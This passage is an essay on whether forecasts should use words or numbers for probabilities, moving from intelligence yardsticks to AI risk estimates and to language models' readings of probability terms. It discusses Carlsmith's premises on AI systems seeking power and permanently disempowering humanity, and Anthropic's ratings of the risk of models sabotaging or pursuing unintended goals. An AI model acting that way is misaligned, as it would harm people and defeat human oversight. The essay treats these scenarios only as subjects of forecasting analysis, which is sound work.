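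The evidence on numeracy supports Dhami and Mandel more clearly. The studies in their 2022 review suggest that readers who are bad with numbers have trouble with words too. More numerate people distinguish better between probability terms, interpret them more consistently across subjects, and give them meanings closer to the official ranges. In a study of medical information, more numerate people remembered the numbers better but did not find them more understandable or trustworthy. Another study found that precise numbers did not harm the performance of people with extremely low numeracy scores compared with those with extremely high ones. So poor numeracy is a reason to explain probabilities carefully, but not much of a reason to prefer "unlikely" to "20%". Most of this research is on patients and the public, however, and ministers may differ.

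### False precision, and the case for fewer bands

Some analysts in the DIA's trial warned that a percentage could make a hunch look more exact than it was. The former intelligence official Mark Lowenthal makes a similar objection in a widely used textbook, which Friedman and colleagues quote. He asks how a 6-in-10 chance differs from a 7-in-10 chance, apart from the analyst's greater conviction, and concludes that the analyst is still relying on gut feeling.

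The tournament results partly answer this objection. Gut feelings expressed as percentages contained information that coarse categories lost, so the precision was not entirely false. But the objection is also about how readers react. Teigen (2022), in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, describes a "congruence principle", according to which the precision of an estimate should match the uncertainty of the outcome. By this principle, someone who gives an exact figure for something nobody can calculate will seem less credible.

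An analyst could give a range instead, but readers misinterpret ranges too. Dhami and Mandel describe studies in which some people took the upper bound as the correct value and others based their decision on the lower bound alone. In another study, nearly half of the participants given a range waited for more information, even though waiting was costly and they already had a best estimate.

A former analyst draws the opposite conclusion from Dhami and Mandel about false precision. In *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, the analyst proposes replacing ICD 203's seven bands with four. The writer argues that nobody can forecast human behavior to within five percentage points, that four categories are easier to use, and that analysts would therefore be more willing to make a call. The writer has written or edited thousands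 of assessments and recalls that only a tiny percentage used the ICD 203 framework, while most analysts just wrote "likely" or "unlikely".

"Likely" and "unlikely" each cover 25 points on the ICD 203 scale, so the objection to five-point increments misdescribes it. The claim that four bands would be more accurate is also doubtful. Merging bands cannot improve a well-calibrated forecast, and using three equal bands reduced the tournament forecasters' accuracy by about 12%, compared with 0.7% for ICD 203's seven. Merging could help analysts who are overconfident at the extremes, but training might help them without discarding information from other analysts' forecasts.

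The point about which terms analysts use is much stronger. If they write only "likely" and "unlikely", the scale in practice is closer to two bands than seven, and the loss with two equal bands is 31%. Four bands that people use would then be an improvement, but so would percentages, and an analyst who can't distinguish 65% from 70% can round to the nearest ten.

### Risk and blame

Critics have also worried that numbers would make decision makers reckless, but a vague phrase had that effect in the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961. Friedman and colleagues recount that the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the plan's chance of success at about 30% but told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote the report thought people would take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy thought the odds were favorable.

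The experiments by Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser support the same conclusion. National security professionals who received numeric probabilities were less willing to support risky actions than those who received words, and more open to gathering further information. This is the opposite of what the critics feared, though it isn't always better, since some risks are worth taking and delay can do harm. Officials seem to become more cautious when given numbers, but more overconfident when they have to produce their own.

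Analysts may also worry that if they say 20% and the event happens, the precise number will hurt their reputations more than "unlikely" would have. Collins and Mandel tested this in two experiments with 859 American and Canadian adults. Some participants imagined that a financial adviser had called a large rise in a stock "unlikely" or given it about a 20% chance (25% in the second experiment). Others got a high-probability forecast, either "likely" or a number. Participants then learned whether the stock had risen and rated the adviser.

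Advisers who gave the low-probability forecast as a number kept more credibility when it turned out wrong, but those who said "unlikely" got more credit when it turned out right. For high-probability forecasts, the format made no difference. Directionality again explains the results. "Unlikely" sounds like advice not to buy, so people praise or blame the adviser for that advice, while "a 20% chance" is more ambiguous. In the second experiment, credibility depended much more on whether the implied advice had worked out than on how close the stated probability was to the outcome.

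This finding complicates the case for numbers because it gives analysts a selfish reason to prefer words. Events that a well-calibrated analyst gives a 20% chance fail to happen four times out of five. Saying "unlikely" instead of "20%" would therefore bring the analyst extra credit four times for each time it did extra damage. In both experiments the extra damage was larger than the extra credit, but less than four times as large. But intelligence agencies may care most about the rare failure that leads to an inquiry, and numbers offer some protection in that case. Dhami and Mandel also cite a study of forecasts that combine a word and a number. Forecasters who put the word first, as in "unlikely, 20%", lost more credibility after an error than those who put the number first.

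## What does the evidence mean for forecasts of AI risk?

Dhami and Mandel wrote about intelligence agencies, and none of the experiments described so far involved reading a forecast about AI, so applying their argument to AI risk is an extrapolation. It seems reasonable, because governments and AI companies describe these risks in the same kinds of words. But an AI catastrophe is harder to forecast than a coup or an invasion, since nothing like it has happened before, and many estimates of the worst outcomes are below 1%.

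### How people describe AI risk now

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre uses the terms of the British yardstick in its AI forecasts. In *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (2025), it judged that fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyberattacks were "unlikely to 2027". If defenses failed to keep up, it saw a "realistic possibility" (officially 40% to just under 50%) that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027. Five of its six key judgments contain "almost certainly". The centre shows the yardstick once, near the top. It doesn't put the range in brackets after each term, although that format worked best for Wintle and colleagues' readers.

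In April 2026, Liz Kendall, the British technology secretary, and Dan Jarvis, the security minister, warned in their *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* that new AI models were becoming able to find weaknesses in software and write code to exploit them, which used to take rare expertise. News like this should presumably raise the probability behind a forecast of "unlikely", but readers who see only the word learn of a change only when the probability moves into the range covered by another word.

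The AI company Anthropic uses terms that are not on the American, British or NATO scales. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that there was "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of its models acting on their own in ways that substantially contribute to a later catastrophe. In February 2026, Anthropic called this risk "very low but not negligible" for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. That August, it raised its broader estimate of the risk from misalignment (AI pursuing goals its developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low". It cited recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The two terms show that the estimate rose, but not whether it doubled or grew tenfold.

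Professional forecasters usually give numbers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median expert gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028, and the median member of the public by 2037. Respondents also forecast how long a task AI would be able to handle at that success rate by the end of 2026, when anyone can check their answers. The three groups' medians were between 3 and 3.5 hours.

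### One argument in words and in numbers

Arguments about AI risk often link several uncertain claims. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, breaks Anthropic's August report into such claims, including that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". Readers can't multiply probabilities together when they are expressed in words like these.

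An older argument shows how much this matters. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, estimated the chance that AI systems permanently take power from humanity by 2070, with catastrophic results. He split the scenario into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. The table adds the ICD 203 term and range for each estimate. Two estimates, 80% and 95%, each fall on a boundary between bands, and the table puts them in the higher band.

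| Premise | Carlsmith's estimate | ICD 203 term | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building capable AI that plans and understands power becomes feasible | 65% | likely | 55–80% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | very likely | 80–95% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | unlikely | 20–45% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do great damage (over $1 trillion, say) | 65% | likely | 55–80% |
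| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | unlikely | 20–45% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | almost certain | 95–99% |

Carlsmith's six probabilities multiply to 5.1%. A reader who had only the verbal terms and their official ranges could get any answer from 0.9% (0.55 × 0.80 × 0.20 × 0.55 × 0.20 × 0.95) to 12% (0.80 × 0.95 × 0.45 × 0.80 × 0.45 × 0.99), a 13-fold difference.

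This overstates the typical error. A reader who took the middle of every band would get 4.1%, which is close to Carlsmith's own estimate. His estimate also ran from about 1% to about 40% when he tried low and high values for the premises. But that range expresses doubt about whether the estimate is right. The range from the words comes from not knowing what the estimate is, so switching to words would add that uncertainty without reducing Carlsmith's doubt.

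Carlsmith worried that the number of premises might distort the result. People hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so each extra premise tends to lower the product. Because he had used numbers, he could check this by restating the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%. The product was again about 5%. In ICD 203's terms, the shorter version could mean anything from 2% to 16% (again using the higher band for a number on a boundary), so the same opinion would give a different range depending on how he divided it into premises.

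By May 2022, Carlsmith had raised the estimate to more than 10%. ICD 203 would call both 5.1% and, say, 11% "very unlikely", so readers given only that term couldn't tell that the estimate had doubled. The term would also change the tone. Carlsmith called the risk "disturbingly substantive", which draws attention to the possibility that the catastrophe will happen, while "very unlikely" draws attention to the possibility that it won't. Carlsmith wrote that even numbers that readers should hold very lightly communicate his best guesses better than a phrase like "significant risk" and make it easier to disagree productively.

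### Risks below 1%

ICD 203 has no term for risks below 1%, so its terms cannot distinguish a 0.1% risk from a 0.01% risk. With a world population of about 8 billion, a 0.1% chance of human extinction means 8 million expected deaths, compared with 800,000 for a 0.01% chance.

*Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception* (Mandel, 2023) discusses a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters and specialists estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100. The superforecasters' median was 0.38% for AI and 0.074% for nuclear technology. AI experts' median for AI was 3%, and nuclear experts' median for nuclear technology was 0.55%. Among both superforecasters and specialists, the median for AI was just over five times the median for nuclear technology. Only the 3% figure falls inside any band of ICD 203, while NATO's "highly unlikely", which means under 10%, covers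 all four.

Many readers treat all numbers this small as roughly zero. Large numbers can confuse people too. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, bewildered experts by calling herself a techno-optimist because she gave AI catastrophe only a 15% chance. A comparison such as "five times the same group's estimate for nuclear technology" would probably help, and forecasters need numbers to make one.

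### Can anyone put a number on something unprecedented?

The story about Khan comes from critics who think these numbers should not guide policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that a forecaster has only three ways to convince a skeptic. The first is to count similar past events, as car insurers do, but there are no past events like extinction from AI. The second is to calculate the risk from a reliable theory. Astronomers can partly do this for asteroids by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts, but nobody has an equivalent model of technological progress and politics. The third is personal judgment, and the judgments in the 2022 tournament differed widely. A quarter of AI experts put the risk of extinction at 12% or more, while a quarter of superforecasters put it close to zero. The participants had spent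 months trying to persuade each other, and few changed their minds.

Track records can't settle who is right either. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always states the true probability and another who does too, except that he never goes below 1%. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the second forecaster is wrong on only 1% of questions, and by less than a percentage point each time. If the two answer different questions, it would take about a trillion forecasts to tell reliably from their Brier scores which is better. If they answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough, but even the large tournament that Friedman and colleagues studied had only 380.

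The extinction tournament has an even shorter record. By mid-2025, 38 of its near-term questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate. Their scores therefore give no reason to prefer the superforecasters' 0.38% to the specialists' 3%.

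Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they could reasonably accept, and that a guess does not provide one. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, repeats their case and recommends policies, such as early warning systems and whistleblower protections, that help or at least do no harm whether the risk is large or negligible.

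This is a good reason not to base a law on Carlsmith's 5%, but it is not a reason to write "very unlikely" instead. Those words would rest on the same guess and make it harder to see how rough the guess is. Skeptics make such judgments too. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is "likely" to increase existential risk, and they have no past cases or reliable theory to support that either. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), Molly Hickman, who worked for the forecasting website Metaculus, asks how much it would increase the risk. She also objects to calling a risk "negligible", since different people will understand that word differently.

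Hickman's best example is Russia's invasion of Ukraine, another event without many close precedents. On January 28, 2022, President Biden called an invasion a "distinct possibility", a phrase that Kent and Foster had tried to ban. Metaculus forecasters put the probability of an invasion at 34% in mid-December, 45% on the day Biden spoke and 70% two weeks later. The invasion began on February 24. One success proves little about accuracy, but the numbers let readers follow how the forecasters' opinion changed.

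Another of Hickman's examples unintentionally supports using numbers. She imagines someone who puts extinction from AI at one in a million and gives a huge AI-enabled cyberattack a 1% chance. If the attack happened, this person would raise their extinction estimate to one in a thousand. These numbers contradict each other, because a 1% chance of reaching a one-in-a-thousand risk already makes the overall risk at least one in 100,000, ten times the original estimate. If the person had said "negligible" before the attack and "very low" after it, nobody could have found the mistake.

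Mandel agrees with much of the skeptics' argument. He calls the risk from artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks) an extreme case of how hard it is to find comparable events. He writes that the arguments on both sides rely on loose analogies and that cost-benefit calculations about such risks deserve little or no confidence. He still uses other people's numbers to compare how they perceive different dangers, but he says explicitly that he is not estimating the actual risk. Experts and the public agree that AI is the greatest of these risks, but he thinks their agreement doesn't show whether they are right. This is a sensible way to use badly grounded numbers, because they are much better evidence of what people believe than of what will happen.

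### What a number leaves out

Readers can't judge the evidence behind a forecast from a percentage alone. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed two of Anthropic's "very low" ratings from February 2026. METR (2026) agreed with the one for the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 acting on its own, although it thought several of the supporting claims were weak. It rejected the argument for the other, which concerned AI automating research and development, and wrote in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. If Anthropic had written "0.5%" both times, readers would have needed METR's reviews just as much. Stating analytic confidence separately, as intelligence agencies do, would be useful whether a company uses words or numbers.

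A number also needs a clearly defined event. The National Cyber Security Centre judged that AI will "almost certainly" make elements of cyber intrusion more effective. Replacing that phrase with "97%" would add very little, because the sentence doesn't specify how much more effective. Carlsmith admitted that his own premises were too loosely worded for a prediction market. Precise definitions can mislead too. In July 2023 Metaculus forecasters gave a 92% chance that machines would reach "parity" with human intelligence by 2040. The question defined parity as a machine beating at least two of three graduate students on a two-hour exam. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with a later forecast of 96%, but thought the definition was so watered down that the forecast meant little for policy.

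A forecast of AI risk needs to specify a date as well as an event. If the risk is the same every year, a 10% chance of catastrophe within a decade means about 1% a year, while a 10% chance within a century means about 0.1%. Quoting Carlsmith's 5% without "by 2070", or the tournament's 0.38% without "by 2100", leaves out part of the forecast.

### When language models write the forecast

Language models now write and summarize forecasts, so it matters how they interpret probability words. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Llama, to rate each of 11 expressions from 0 to 100. They repeated each question ten times and compared the averages with a 1990 synthesis of 20 studies of human readers.

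The models put the expressions in the same order as people and gave nearly the same numbers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest gap between them and people was on "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people. The models' answers also varied most from one model to another on that word. People disagree about it too, and their answers cluster near zero and near 50.

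For the other expressions, including both "likely" and "unlikely", the models tended to give somewhat higher numbers than people did. If a model also uses each word to express the higher number, people will underestimate the probability it is reporting. A patient might then be too reassured when a model writes that side effects are "unlikely". The gap may be slightly larger for negative words, but the evidence for that is weak. Asking each model to explain its answers usually made them more consistent without removing the upward shift.

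Earlier models also differed from people. *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) found that GPT-4 gave reliably different numbers from people for 12 of 17 expressions. For "likely", the medians were 15 points apart.

Petridis and colleagues also tested how consistently models convert between numbers and words. They gave each model a number, asked for a word to describe it, and then asked separately what number that word meant. The best model, GPT-5.5, was off from the original number by 4.5 points on average, and Claude Opus 4.5 was off by 6.6. Always answering 50 would give an average error of 25 points, and four smaller models did worse. The test used words on their own and a single wording of each question, so errors in real reports could be larger or smaller. Petridis and colleagues cite earlier work in which models gave the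 same word a higher number when they believed the statement it was attached to, an effect much stronger than in people.

Even an error of a few percentage points would be larger than most estimates of extinction risk. Suppose a model summarizes a 0.4% forecast as "very unlikely", and a second model or a person uses ICD 203 to turn the phrase back into a number. The result would be 5–20%, at least 12 times the original. A model that summarizes forecasts should therefore copy the number, the event and the date exactly. If the source gives only a word from an official scale, the model should quote the word with its official range and not make up a percentage.

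Forecasts that models produce themselves can be numerical from the start. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) gives probabilities from three AI forecasting services, along with their reasoning. It also includes expert forecasts for some of the same events, so readers can compare the two sets and later check which was more accurate.
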